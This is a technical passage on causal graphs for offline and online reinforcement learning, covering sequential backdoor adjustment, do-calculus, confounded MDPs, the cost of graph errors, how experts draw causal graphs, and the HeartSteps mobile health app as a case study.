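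The graph helps the analyst choose Z. The direct causes of the action are always sufficient, as *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* shows, but the criterion often allows a more convenient set. Suppose a patient's wealth affects which treatment they get, and otherwise affects recovery only through diet. The backdoor path is X ← wealth → diet → Y, so an analyst who has no data on wealth can adjust for diet instead.

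An effect that the backdoor criterion covers is identifiable. In *A Review of Causal Decision Making*, Ge, Cai and colleagues (2026) call an effect identifiable if any two models that satisfy the assumptions (here, those in the graph) and produce the same distribution of data must also give the same effect. The effect of an order is not identifiable if the store does not log its errors.

### Two treatments in sequence

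Suppose doctors give patients a first treatment, X₁. Some patients then develop a complication, L, and the doctors consider it when deciding whether to give a second treatment, X₂. An analyst wants to know how many patients would recover if everyone received both treatments.

After the first treatment, 30% of patients develop the complication. The doctors give the second treatment to 20% of patients without the complication and 90% of patients with it. Among patients who receive both treatments, 80% of those without the complication recover, compared with 50% of those with it. For 1,000 patients who received the first treatment, the numbers are:

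| | No complication | Complication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Received the second treatment | 140 | 270 | 410 |
| Received it and recovered | 112 | 135 | 247 |
| Would recover if everyone received it | 560 | 150 | 710 |

The raw recovery rate among patients who received both treatments is 247/410, or 0.60. The adjusted rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. The raw rate is too low because 66% of these patients had the complication, but only 30% would have it if everyone received both treatments.

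Ordinary backdoor adjustment for L works here only because every patient in the table had the same first treatment. Suppose a lottery assigned half the patients to the first treatment, and 70% of the others developed the complication. Suppose also that, among patients who get the second treatment, recovery depends only on the complication. If everyone got the second treatment, the recovery rate without the first would be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59. The first treatment therefore raises recovery by 12 percentage points, from 59% to 71%, by preventing complications.

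An analyst who combined the two treatments into one action and adjusted once for L would miss this. Half of all patients have the complication, so the adjusted rate would be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65 both with and without the first treatment. The first treatment would appear to do nothing, because averaging over the same mix of complications in both groups removes its benefit. Leaving L out would bring back the raw rate of 0.60. Both approaches fail because L is a common cause of the second treatment and recovery, and also a mediator of the first treatment's effect.

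Conditioning on L can even make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose half of all patients are frail, frailty is not recorded, and only patients who are not frail recover. L is a harmless symptom that appears in anyone who took the first drug or is frail. The drug has no other effect. Among patients with the symptom, half of those who took the drug recover. None of those who did not take it recover, because they are all frail. The symptom is a collider between the drug and frailty, so holding it fixed makes the drug appear to help patients recover.

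### The sequential backdoor criterion

Pearl and Robins (1995), in *Probabilistic Evaluation of Sequential Plans from Causal Models with Hidden Variables*, solve this problem by checking each action separately. For each action Xₖ in a plan, the analyst does the following:

1. Choose a set of recorded variables that neither Xₖ nor any later action affects, and add the earlier actions and the variables already chosen for them.
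2. Delete the arrows into all later actions, because the plan will set those actions.
3. Delete the arrows out of Xₖ, so that only backdoor paths connect it to the outcome.
4. Check whether the chosen variables d-separate Xₖ from the outcome in the graph that remains.

If every action passes, the effect of the plan is identifiable. For the two treatments, it is

P(y | do(x₁), do(x₂)) = Σ over l of P(y | x₁, l, x₂) P(l | x₁)

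The formula weights each value of L by its probability after the first treatment in the plan. It therefore uses a complication rate of 0.3 with the first treatment and 0.7 without it, whereas the single adjustment used 0.5 for both. It also gives the correct result for the useless drug, which is no effect. Everyone who takes the drug has the symptom, and half of them recover. Among those who do not take it, half have the symptom and never recover, while the other half do not have it and always recover, so the recovery rate is 50% in both groups.

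For a longer plan, with variables L₁ to Lₙ recorded just before actions X₁ to Xₙ, the formula becomes

P(y | do(x₁), …, do(xₙ)) = Σ over l₁, …, lₙ of P(y | x₁, l₁, …, xₙ, lₙ) × Π over k of P(lₖ | earlier x and l)

This is James Robins's g-computation formula. *Identifying the consequences of dynamic treatment* (2010) derives it from a condition called stability, without relying on a causal graph. Stability relates how variables behave in the records to how they behave under the plan. An analyst can justify it by assuming no unmeasured confounders or, alternatively, sequential irrelevance.

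Some hidden factors don't prevent us from estimating the effect of a sequence of actions from past records. In an example that Pearl and Robins take from Robins, a physician prescribes X₁, and a second physician consults observations Z before prescribing X₂. Part of the patient's history, U₁, affects X₁ and Z. The patient's disposition to recover, U₂, affects Z and survival, Y. Neither U₁ nor U₂ is in the data.

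After the deletions, the only remaining backdoor path from X₁ is X₁ ← U₁ → Z ← U₂ → Y. Z is a collider on this path, so the path is blocked as long as the analyst does not condition on Z at this stage. For X₂, conditioning on X₁ and Z blocks every backdoor path. Both actions therefore pass, and the formula for two treatments applies with Z in place of L. This result depends on the graph having no arrow from Z to Y. If Z directly affected survival, the path X₁ ← U₁ → Z → Y would be open and X₁ would fail.

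### From fixed plans to policies

Good treatment usually depends on how the patient is doing. To evaluate a policy, the analyst inserts its decision rule into the same formula. For a policy π that always gives the first treatment and then responds to the complication,

P(y | do(π)) = Σ over l and x₂ of P(y | x₁, l, x₂) P(l | x₁) π(x₂ | l)

Suppose that patients who get only the first treatment recover 90% of the time without the complication and 30% of the time with it. If nobody got the second treatment, 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72% of patients would recover, barely more than the 71% if everyone got it. If only patients with the complication got it, 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78% would recover. The analyst can find this better policy even if no doctor has ever followed it consistently.

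*Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans* (2012) shows how to evaluate such policies with algorithms designed for fixed actions. The analyst must know how the fixed actions affect the joint distribution of the outcome and the covariates, because the policy responds to the covariates. Bareinboim and colleagues extend the sequential backdoor criterion to policies. Their criterion is stricter than the one for fixed actions because a policy adds arrows from the covariates to the actions, which can open new paths.

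### What off-policy evaluation assumes

Reinforcement learning researchers call this task off-policy evaluation: estimating how well one policy would do from records that another policy produced. One standard method, inverse propensity weighting, multiplies each recorded outcome by

Π over t of π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | history up to t)

where b is the behaviour policy. In the example, a patient who received the second treatment without having the complication counts 1/0.2 = 5 times, because four similar patients did not receive it. A patient who received it with the complication counts 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 times. The 112 and 135 recoveries become 560 and 150, which gives 710 out of 1,000 again.

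The other standard method, dynamic programming, works backwards from the last action. It first estimates the expected outcome for each complete history, then averages over what could happen at each earlier stage. Both methods are rearrangements of the adjustment formula, and they give the same answer if there are enough data. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated programme for alcohol dependence, in which a physician chooses an initial treatment and then decides whether to intensify it. For the policy of starting with behavioural therapy and then adding medication, both methods give an expected outcome of 0.676, which matches the model that generated the data.

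To evaluate a fixed plan, weighting uses only the records that follow it. If the behaviour policy chose between two actions at random at each of 20 steps, that would be about one record in a million. In an MDP, earlier states and actions have no direct arrows to the next state or reward, so the agent can learn P(s′ | s, a) and the expected reward from every record that includes s and a. It can then use Bellman's equation to combine these estimates, even if no record follows the whole plan.

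Both methods usually assume that there are no unmeasured confounders. As Bareinboim and colleagues define it, this means that the recorded history must contain every recorded variable that directly affects an action, and any remaining influence on the action must be independent of the background factors behind all other variables. If both conditions hold, every action passes the sequential backdoor test. When the assumption fails, the calculations still run, and their output doesn't reveal the problem. In the clinic from the first section, both methods estimate that treatment 0 cures nobody, although it would cure 40% of patients.

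The assumption is stronger than necessary. Bareinboim and colleagues give a two-stage example in which one hidden factor affects the first treatment and the patient's initial condition, and another affects the second treatment and a later test result. The outcome depends on the initial condition and the second treatment, but not on the test result. Adjusting for the initial condition is enough despite the unmeasured confounders. For a policy that sets the second treatment to the opposite of the initial condition, weighting the records gives the correct expected outcome of 0.9.

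Bareinboim and colleagues call the no-confounder assumption opaque and untestable in practice. Drawing the graph splits this assumption into specific claims about who knew what and which variables affect the outcome. Someone who knows the clinic can then dispute the claims one at a time, although the graph does not make the assumption testable.

### The three rules of do-calculus

The backdoor criterion does not cover every identifiable effect. In some graphs, an analyst can identify the effect through a mediator even when no set of recorded variables blocks the backdoor paths. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) developed a more general approach, now known as do-calculus, with three rules for rewriting an expression that contains interventions. The aim is to reach an expression with no do-operator, which the analyst can estimate from records.

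In the rules, X, Y, Z and W are separate sets of variables, and ⊥ means "is d-separated from". Any of the sets except Y may be empty.

- **Ignoring an observation.** P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Y ⊥ Z given X and W in the graph without arrows into X. Once x is set and w is known, z carries no further information about y.
- **Exchanging an action for an observation.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if Y ⊥ Z given X and W in the graph without arrows into X or out of Z. If no backdoor path is open, seeing z is as good as setting it.
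- **Ignoring an action.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Y ⊥ Z given X and W in the graph without arrows into X or into Z(W). Here Z(W) is the part of Z that has no directed path to W once the arrows into X are gone. Setting z then makes no difference to y.

The rules give the formula for two treatments in four steps, if a lottery decides the first treatment and the complication is the only common cause of the second treatment and recovery:

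1. By ordinary probability, P(y | do(x₁), do(x₂)) = Σ over l of P(y | l, do(x₁), do(x₂)) P(l | do(x₁), do(x₂)).
2. The second treatment comes after the complication and cannot affect it. Ignoring that action reduces the last factor to P(l | do(x₁)).
3. No backdoor path connects the first treatment to the complication. Exchanging the action for an observation gives P(l | x₁).
4. The only backdoor path to recovery is X₂ ← L → Y, which L blocks. The same exchange turns the other factor into P(y | l, x₁, x₂).

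*Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2012) proves that if an effect is identifiable from the graph, some sequence of the three rules, combined with ordinary probability, turns it into an expression that contains only observational quantities. The proof uses an algorithm that decides whether an effect is identifiable, so an analyst can check whether a derivation exists without searching for one by hand. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) notes that the same result holds for effects within a subgroup, P(y | do(x), z).

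The rules of do-calculus are complete only for particular types of problem. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (2026) shows that they are not complete for a related problem, universal identifiability. Completeness also concerns only what follows from the graph, so an effect that can't be identified from the graph alone may become identifiable if the analyst adds an assumption about the functions, such as linearity. An identifiable effect may still be hard to estimate from a finite sample, because identification assumes that the distribution of the data is known.

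### Why a general confounded MDP defeats the method

In a general confounded MDP, a hidden factor affects the action, the reward and the next state. The graph therefore contains both Aₜ → Rₜ and Aₜ ↔ Rₜ, and the same pair of arrows connects Aₜ to Sₜ₊₁. Neither of the do-calculus rules that could remove do(aₜ) applies. To exchange do(aₜ) for an observation, the analyst deletes the arrows out of Aₜ, but the two-headed arrow still connects the action to the reward. To ignore the action, the analyst deletes the arrows into Aₜ, but Aₜ → Rₜ remains. No recorded variable lies on either connection, so conditioning cannot block them. Because do-calculus is complete, its failure here means that no formula can give the effect from the recorded data.

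A second store, adapted from one that Bareinboim and colleagues construct, makes this concrete. Its manager follows the same rule as before, but the rest of the system is different:

- Aₜ = Sₜ ⊕ Uₜ
- Rₜ = Wₜ
- Sₜ₊₁ = (Sₜ and Aₜ) ⊕ Dₜ

In the original store's records, Uₜ equals Sₜ ⊕ Aₜ. Substituting this into the original equations gives the second store's profit and next stock. If both stores start with the same stock, their records have the same distribution over any number of days. The second store also fits the original graph, because an arrow allows an effect but doesn't require one. Yet matching the order to the stock earns 0.82 a day in the original store and 0.1 in the second, where orders have no effect on profit.

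The two stores' complete histories have the same distribution, so no function of those histories can tell the stores apart, even though every combination of stock, order, profit and next stock occurs in the records with positive probability. Fu, Qi and colleagues (2022) note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* that the effects of actions in a confounded MDP remain unidentified even if the analyst conditions on the entire past. They add an instrument to the records and assume that the hidden confounders have no memory from one step to the next.

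## What exactly must be known to draw the graph, and what does a mistake cost?

None of these methods can help until someone knows which arrows belong in the graph. If an analyst left out the two-headed arrow between the order and the profit in the inventory example, the adjustment formula would give a wrong figure.

Bareinboim and colleagues describe three ways to obtain a graph. An engineer can adopt a template such as the graph of an MDP, draw a graph from knowledge of the field, or infer one from data with a discovery algorithm. A template saves work, but the engineer must accept its assumptions about the world.

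### Five kinds of knowledge

Drawing a graph starts with a list of variables, which should include important unrecorded causes. If a common cause is missing, its effects will be correlated in ways that the arrows do not explain. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, note that drawing the cause as a hidden variable solves this problem. The variables also need narrow definitions. For example, Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection on modern methods*, recommend "years of schooling" over "education". There is no agreed point at which to stop adding variables, and *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research*, a review of published guidance, gives no fixed number of common causes for a good graph.

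The variables then need a time order and a time grain, which is the interval between measurements. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* defines each node as a variable at a specific time, so a feedback loop becomes a chain of repeated nodes. Suppose poor sleep worsens pain and pain worsens sleep. With weekly records, the graph would need a loop because each affects the other within the same week. With daily records, Monday night's sleep affects Tuesday's pain, which affects Tuesday night's sleep, so every arrow points forward in time.

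The next step is to decide, for each pair of variables, whether the earlier one might directly affect the later one and whether the two might share a hidden cause. The answers can differ. For example, a doctor may be sure that a rash does not affect recovery but suspect that an unrecorded infection both causes the rash and slows recovery.

Finally, drawing the graph requires knowing whether its structure stays the same over time. An MDP normally reuses the same arrows and probabilities at every step. Gazi and colleagues give the example of a car-racing game, where the important variables and dynamics hardly change between deployments. In mobile health, by contrast, social and technological changes can alter both the variables and their relationships within a few years. Sometimes only the strength of an effect changes. If users tire of a reminder to exercise, the arrow from reminder to exercise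 is still correct, but estimates of its effect from old records are out of date.

### Counting the judgements

Drawing the graph for a problem with ten state variables, one action and one reward takes 187 yes-or-no judgements. Of these, 121 (11 × 11) are about whether each of the ten current state variables and the action directly affects each of the ten next-state variables and the reward. The other 66 (12 × 11 / 2) are about whether a hidden cause connects each pair of variables among the action, the reward and the ten next-state variables. There are therefore 2¹⁸⁷, or about 2 × 10⁵⁶, possible graphs. With 20 state variables, the number of judgements rises to 672.

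This count already leaves out the state variables' effects on the action, effects within a single step, effects that skip a step, and hidden causes that last for several steps. It also assumes that the structure stays the same at every step. If the structure could change at each of 20 steps, there would be 3,740 judgements to make.

The graph's strong claims are its missing arrows. If all the variables are binary, the reward's 11 possible direct causes have 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations of values, and each combination can have its own average reward. Deleting the arrow from one state variable to the reward means that changing that variable alone never changes the average reward. The 2,048 averages must then match in pairs, which imposes 1,024 exact equalities.

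For this reason, it is not cautious to draw only the most certain arrows. In *Investigating the validity of structure learning algorithms in identifying risk factors* (2024), a diabetes expert drew a graph of 22 variables with 37 high-confidence arrows, or 51 with the moderate-confidence arrows added. The 22 variables form 231 pairs, so the smaller graph rules out a direct effect for 194 pairs and the larger one for 180. The 14 additional pairs are ones where the expert had moderate confidence in a direct effect. Rodrigues and colleagues advise starting with every arrow in place and asking which can be removed.

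### Which judgements a question needs

Most questions need only some of the 187 judgements. The table assumes that the data include all ten state variables and that hidden causes last only one step.

| Question | What must be true | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| How does the action affect the immediate reward in each state? | The action and the reward share no hidden cause | 1 of the 66 pairs |
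| How well would a policy do over many steps? | The action shares no hidden cause with the reward or any next-state variable | 11 of the 66 pairs |
| Can an agent that sets the action itself ignore one state variable? | The variable does not directly affect the reward or the other nine next-state variables | 10 of the 121 arrows |

Answering the first two questions doesn't require assuming that any of the 121 arrows is absent, because the analyst can condition on all ten current state variables whether or not they matter, although this takes more data. The other 55 pairs in the second row do not involve the action. Hidden causes shared by these pairs make the next-state variables and reward vary together, which the analyst can capture by estimating their joint distribution.

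If hidden causes last longer, conditioning on everything is less safe. Guo, Lundborg and Zhao (2022), in *Confounder Selection*, compare rules for choosing adjustment variables by how much of the graph each one requires. They say that the full graph is rarely known in practice, and they discuss three rules that need less:

- **Adjust for everything recorded before the treatment.** This requires only the time order. It fails if one of the variables is a collider between two hidden causes, such as Z in the example that Pearl and Robins use. The statistician Donald Rubin nevertheless defended the rule in 2009, saying he could not think of a credible real case in which he would leave such a variable unbalanced.
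- **Adjust for the common causes of treatment and outcome.** This works if the data include every relevant variable from before the treatment. It can fail otherwise. If wealth affects treatment and also affects recovery through diet, but the data include only diet, the rule leaves diet out because diet does not affect treatment. The backdoor path through wealth then stays open.
- **Adjust for anything that causes the treatment, the outcome or both.** This rule would include diet. VanderWeele and Shpitser proved in 2011 that it works whenever some subset of the recorded variables would be enough. The proof also assumes that no effects happen to cancel exactly.

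With ten candidate variables, the last rule requires ten judgements about causes and none about the arrows between the candidates. But the analyst must still judge that the recorded variables include a sufficient set, which is a claim about hidden causes. Some questions also require less work. Rodrigues and colleagues note that an analyst who wants the total effect of a treatment does not need to list the mediators.

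### What the data can check

Data can contradict many of the claims in a graph. In the ten-variable problem, if a state variable has no arrow to the reward and no hidden cause links the two, they should be independent given the action and the other nine state variables. Similarly, two next-state variables that share no hidden cause should be independent given the current state and the action.

The 11 pairs that include the action are harder to check. As in the clinic without recorded ages, an arrow already connects each pair, so no independence test can reveal whether a hidden cause also connects the two variables. An analyst needs these same 11 judgements to evaluate a policy from records.

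*Estimating the effect of COVID-19 on trial design characteristics* gives an example of testing a graph. The researchers had registered a graph in which the features of a clinical trial, such as having a control group or being randomised, did not affect one another. They later judged this probably false, because they counted every trial without a control group as not randomised. They tested all the independences that a revised graph implied, and rejected those for which the 95% confidence interval of the correlation lay entirely outside −0.05 to 0.05. They then added plausible dependencies until none of the graph's implied independences was rejected.

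Repairing the graph after a failed test requires judgement, because the test shows that something is missing but not which arrow to add. Passing the tests is also weak evidence for the graph if the researchers used the same data to revise it. With small samples, a test may miss a real dependence.

Another check compares adjustment sets. If a graph implies that adjusting for either wealth or diet is enough, the two estimates should differ only by sampling error. *Combining directed acyclic graphs and the change-in-estimate procedure as a novel approach* uses this principle to find graphs that fit the data, and recommends reporting all of them. Agreement does not rule out a hidden confounder, because both estimates could have the same bias.

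### The cost of leaving out one hidden cause

Suppose half of all patients are frail and the other half are robust, but nobody records which. Doctors treat 90% of the frail patients and 10% of the robust ones. With treatment, 40% of frail patients and 80% of robust patients recover. An analyst draws an arrow from treatment to recovery and omits the two-headed arrow that represents frailty. For 1,000 patients, the numbers are:

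| | Frail | Robust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Treated | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Treated and recovered | 180 | 40 | 220 |
| Would recover if doctors treated everyone | 200 | 400 | 600 |

In the records, 220 of the 500 treated patients (44%) recover. If doctors treated everyone, 60% would recover. The analyst's graph implies that these two rates are the same.

This error can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose 30% of frail patients and 70% of robust patients recover without treatment, so the treatment adds ten percentage points in each group. The records include 50 frail and 450 robust untreated patients, of whom 15 + 315 = 330 recover, or 66%. The treatment therefore appears to lower the recovery rate by 22 points, although it raises the rate by ten.

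Collecting more records of the same kind would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. The 95% confidence interval for the treated patients' recovery rate runs from about 40% to 48% with 500 treated patients, but narrows to between 43.6% and 44.4% with 50,000.

The size of the error depends on how strongly the hidden cause affects both treatment and recovery. Frail patients make up 90% of those treated but 50% of all patients, a difference of 0.4, and their recovery rate with treatment is 0.4 lower than that of robust patients. Multiplying the two differences gives 0.16, the gap between 60% and 44%. If doctors instead treated 55% of frail patients and 45% of robust ones, the error would be only 0.05 × 0.4, or two percentage points. Researchers can estimate such errors in advance by simulating a system that violates their graph, as the HeartSteps team did.

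An analyst could also make the opposite mistake and draw a two-headed arrow where no hidden cause exists. This does not bias any estimate, but the analyst would wrongly conclude that the records cannot identify the effect, and might run an unnecessary experiment or give up.

### Errors that slow an online learner

An agent that assigns the treatment at random does not need to know about frailty to learn the average effect. Frail patients make up about half of each group, so the agent sees 60% of treated patients and 50% of untreated patients recover. With just under 400 patients in each group, it would have a four in five chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing recovery rates in the doctors' records would still lead it to the wrong choice, even with a million records.

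Unnecessary arrows slow down an online agent, because it learns separately about situations that are actually the same. In the treatment problems that Zhang and Bareinboim studied, each irrelevant binary variable raises the regret bound by a factor of √2. The agent still finds the best policy eventually.

Wrongly deleting an arrow is more serious if the agent uses the graph to decide what to try. In the clinic with two order forms, the agent never tries doing nothing, because the graph has no hidden confounder between the form and recovery. Suppose a nurse chooses the form after noticing something about the patient that the agent cannot see. Doing nothing might then be the best option, and the agent would lose reward in every round without finding out.

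An online agent that learns partly by watching can also inherit the bias in records. The algorithm of Lattimore and colleagues treats a factor that happens to be high during observation as if the agent had set it high. If an agent using this algorithm watched the doctors in the frailty example and assumed no hidden cause, it would estimate the same 44% and 66% as the offline analyst.

### Graphs over groups of variables

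An analyst who cannot make every judgement can draw a graph over groups of variables, which Bareinboim and colleagues call a clustered diagram. The usual graph of an MDP can be one, with a single node for all ten state variables. The analyst then makes seven judgements instead of 187. Four are about whether an arrow runs from the current state or action to the next state or reward, and three are about whether a pair of nodes shares a hidden cause.

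An arrow from one group to another means that some variable in the first may affect some variable in the second. The arrow from the current state to the next state therefore stands for up to 100 separate arrows, and leaving it out would rule out all of them.

A grouped graph cannot show which of the ten state variables an agent could ignore, and it implies fewer independences to test. It can also hide a way to identify an effect. Suppose age affects both treatment and recovery. A symptom affects neither, but shares one hidden cause with treatment and another with recovery. The symptom is a collider, so adjusting for age alone gives the right answer. If the analyst merges age and the symptom into a group called "health", adjusting for the group opens the path through the symptom. Do-calculus cannot identify the effect from the grouped graph, because the graph no longer separates the two variables.

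Grouping can also create loops. If blood pressure affects the choice of drug and the drug affects later blood pressure, a single node for blood pressure would need arrows both to and from the drug node.

*Methods in causal inference. Part 1* recommends merging common causes that play a similar role, with separate nodes for different times. *Ethnoracial disparities in breast cancer treatment time and survival* used a stricter rule, merging variables only if they made sense as one broader concept, had the same direct causes and direct effects in the graph, and had similar effects along the relevant paths. This rule would have kept age and the symptom as separate nodes.

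Some experts can give only constraints on the graph, such as "the test result cannot affect the choice of clinic". *DoWhy* (2021), a paper about a software library for causal analysis, suggests that this is common. It also notes that a graph over raw inputs is unlikely to be meaningful for images or text. An agent that learns from a camera would first need variables such as the positions of objects.

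### How much experts' graphs differ

Experts can agree about most of a system and still draw graphs with different implications. In an example from *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020), an aid agency asks two experts about famine. Both say that rainfall affects crop yields, but only one thinks that political conflict can affect famine directly. If the other is right, the agency could prevent all the famine that conflict causes by protecting whatever lies between conflict and famine. If conflict also has a direct effect, that protection would not be enough.

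Rodrigues and colleagues measured a larger disagreement. They held a workshop of two and a half hours on online consultations in English primary care, with 20 participants who included patients, clinicians, researchers and health service managers. One group drew a graph of how these consultations affect the use of hospital services, and the research team drew another from published studies. Between them, the two graphs had 15 confounders:

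| Who included the confounder | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 | Age, income, health condition |
| Research team only | 6 | Gender, clinician's experience |
| Workshop group only | 2 | English language level, digital literacy |

The final graph included all 15 confounders. Using only the workshop's list would have left out six of them, and using only the literature would have left out two. Combining the lists cannot recover a confounder missing from both, and the workshop group's graph included a node for unmeasured confounding because there was not enough time to rule it out. The organisers had planned to go through the arrows one by one and ask which to remove, but the discussion centred on confounders and the research team had to complete the graph afterwards.

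*Consensus elements for observational research on COVID-19-related long-term outcomes* reports that four groups of experts ran out of time to finish their graphs in a two-day remote meeting. A core group of four investigators needed four more meetings to complete one graph, and merged variables such as chronic heart disease and chronic kidney disease to keep it readable.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, gave 20 people descriptions of the eight variables in a standard example about lung disease and asked them to judge the causal relationship between pairs of variables. Their confidence varied widely between people and between questions. Lin and colleagues distinguish experts who make mistakes from experts whose knowledge is correct but incomplete. A lung specialist may know how smoking causes disease but nothing about the risks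 of travel, and leave that part blank. On a finished graph, the blank looks the same as a firm claim that travel has no effect. Rodrigues and colleagues advise recording which arrows the experts removed on purpose.

There is some evidence that experts disagree most about absent arrows. In *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026), two annotators decided which arrows to keep in the same graphs of events during hospital stays. When one annotator kept an arrow, the other also kept it 90% of the time, but when one deleted an arrow, the other agreed only 20% of the time. The reported figures correspond to 45 arrows, of which both annotators kept 36, both deleted one, and they disagreed about eight. Seven of those disagreements were about whether an event delayed the patient's discharge or merely came before it. The 20% figure is very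 uncertain because the study covered only eight cases and the annotators deleted so few arrows. They still chose identical targets for intervention in seven of the eight cases, so their disagreements often did not affect that choice.

Published graphs rarely give readers enough information to judge the arrows. In *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, Deng and Du (2026) reviewed 72 graphs from four journals. The researchers did not say what evidence supported the arrows for 70% of the graphs, and they reported consulting experts for only 15%. In 54% of cases, the analysis adjusted for a different set of variables from the one the graph called for, and in 23 of the 72 cases it adjusted for extra variables. For 19 of the 67 graphs used to identify confounders, the analysis left out some of those confounders, usually because the data were missing.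 Deng and Du did not measure how much these departures changed the estimated effects.

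## What did experts have to assume to draw a graph for a mobile health trial?

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to be more active. Five times a day it decides whether to send a suggestion, such as a 10-minute walk. Gazi and colleagues list four deployments: one with sedentary adults in the US Midwest, two with adults in the Northwest who had mildly raised blood pressure, and one with adults in the Southwest who had obesity. In *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times*, Gao, Lai and colleagues (2025) designed a learning algorithm for the next version around a causal graph that experts drew. Gao, Lai and colleagues gave reasons for leaving several arrows out of the graph and simulated what would happen if some of those arrows belonged in it.

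Each person is due to use the app for 252 days, with five decisions a day, or 1,260 in total. The reward is the person's commitment to being active, which the app measures by survey once a day, so each day's five decisions share one reward. Suggestions can raise commitment by getting people to walk, but people who receive too many tend to stop using the app. An agent that optimized only for the next walk would not account for this risk.

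The decisions within a day do not form an MDP if the state contains only what the app has just observed. The walk after a morning suggestion affects the evening's commitment directly, without passing through anything the app observes in the afternoon. The state therefore has to include part of the day's history, and Gao and colleagues used the graph to work out which part.

### What the arrows and the gaps claim

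| Variable | How the app measures it | Direct causes in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Steps in the 30 minutes before a decision | None |
| Steps afterwards | Steps in the 30 minutes after the decision | The suggestion, the context, and the previous day's engagement and commitment |
| Immediate reaction, such as annoyance | Not measured | The suggestion and the previous day's engagement |
| Engagement | Time spent viewing the app, averaged over seven days with more weight on recent ones | The day's five reactions and the previous day's engagement |
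| Commitment | Daily survey | The day's five step counts, the day's engagement and the previous day's commitment |

The first three variables occur five times a day and the last two occur once. Each day has 43 arrows, excluding those into the suggestions, which the agent sets itself. The time order would allow 215, counting only arrows that start within the day or from the previous day's engagement and commitment, and excluding any between the two immediate effects of one suggestion. The experts therefore assumed that 172 possible direct effects were absent, along with every effect that skips a day.

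The graph has no arrow directly from a suggestion to commitment. Gao and colleagues argue that the suggestions are meant to prompt short bursts of activity, so the benefit should appear in the step count for the next half hour. This assumption would fail if a person read a suggestion at lunchtime and went for a run that evening, outside all the half-hour windows.

No arrow enters the context either, so it is exogenous, meaning that nothing else in the graph affects how much people walk before a decision. This is hard to accept literally, because someone committed to being active probably walks more at all times of day. The graph also has no arrow from context to commitment, so steps just before a decision cannot directly raise commitment, although steps just after it can.

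Gao and colleagues assume that the number of steps a person walks after one suggestion does not affect the number they walk after the next. They justify this by the several hours between decisions, though a long walk at noon could still leave someone too tired for another at three.

The way the app measures engagement conflicts with the graph. Each day's seven-day average drops the viewing time from a week earlier, which still has about a third of the newest day's weight, (6/7)⁷ ≈ 0.34. Viewing time from a week ago therefore helps predict today's engagement even when yesterday's engagement is known, but the graph has no arrow for this.

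Finally, Gao and colleagues assume that the data include every common cause of the measured variables. A week of unrecorded flu would violate this by lowering both step counts and commitment. Earlier days would then help predict later ones in a way that the graph rules out. The flu would not confound the effect of the suggestions, though, because the app has no data on it and so cannot respond to it directly.

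### Reading the state off the graph

The agent must be able to compute its state from the observed history. Together with the current action, the state must also d-separate the rest of that history from all future rewards. Gao and colleagues call such a state a dynamical Bayesian sufficient statistic.

At the third decision of the day, the state consists of seven numbers:

- the previous day's engagement and commitment;
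- the steps after each of the first two decisions;
- whether the app sent a suggestion at each of those decisions;
- the current context.

After 100 days, the full history contains about 1,700 numbers. The agent can ignore earlier days because every path from them to future rewards goes through the previous day's engagement or commitment. It can ignore the morning's context because that affects commitment only through the steps that followed, which are already in the state.

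The state includes earlier suggestions only because the app does not measure people's immediate reactions. A suggestion affects engagement through the reaction, so the path from suggestion to reaction to engagement to commitment stays open when the reaction is unknown. If the app could measure reactions, including them in the state would block this path, and they would replace the suggestions.

Mediators belong in the state because they show how the person responded. Suppose that half of all users walk after the morning suggestion and half ignore it. An afternoon suggestion raises the expected reward by 2 for those who ignored the first and lowers it by 1 for those who walked. If the state includes only the fact that the morning suggestion was sent, the agent does best by always sending another, for an average gain of 0.5. If the state also includes the step count, the agent can send the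 second suggestion only to those who ignored the first, for an average gain of 1.

Gao and colleagues prove more generally that their state achieves at least as high an optimal value as any other state that fits the same kind of decision process. It does strictly better than a less informative state when no single action is best in every situation that the less informative state treats as the same.

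The proof concerns the best possible policy, but an agent with little data may learn faster from a smaller state. Gao and colleagues compared states by simulating users whose earlier steps changed the effect of later suggestions. An agent whose state included those step counts earned more reward than one that had the earlier contexts instead. A third agent, with neither the step counts nor any contexts, did about as well as the second because it had less to learn.

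### Cutting 60 coefficients to 35

With this state, the problem becomes a periodic MDP, in which the rules may differ between the five decision times but repeat every day. The agent has a Q-function for each decision time k:

Qₖ(s, a) = E[max over a′ of Qₖ₊₁(S′, a′)] for k = 1 to 4

Q₅(s, a) = E[R + 0.99 × max over a′ of Q₁(S′, a′)]

Here R is the day's commitment. The discount applies only overnight, and a factor of 0.99 corresponds to an effective horizon of 100 days.

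The agent estimates these functions by linear regression. Fitting a separate regression for each decision time would take 60 coefficients, which is a lot to learn from one person. Gao and colleagues therefore fitted a single regression to all five:

| What the coefficients describe | Separate regressions | One regression |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, previous engagement and previous commitment | 15 | 6 |
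| Current context | 5 | 1 |
| Earlier steps and suggestions that day | 20 | 8 |
| How the value of sending a suggestion now depends on engagement, commitment and context | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 35 |

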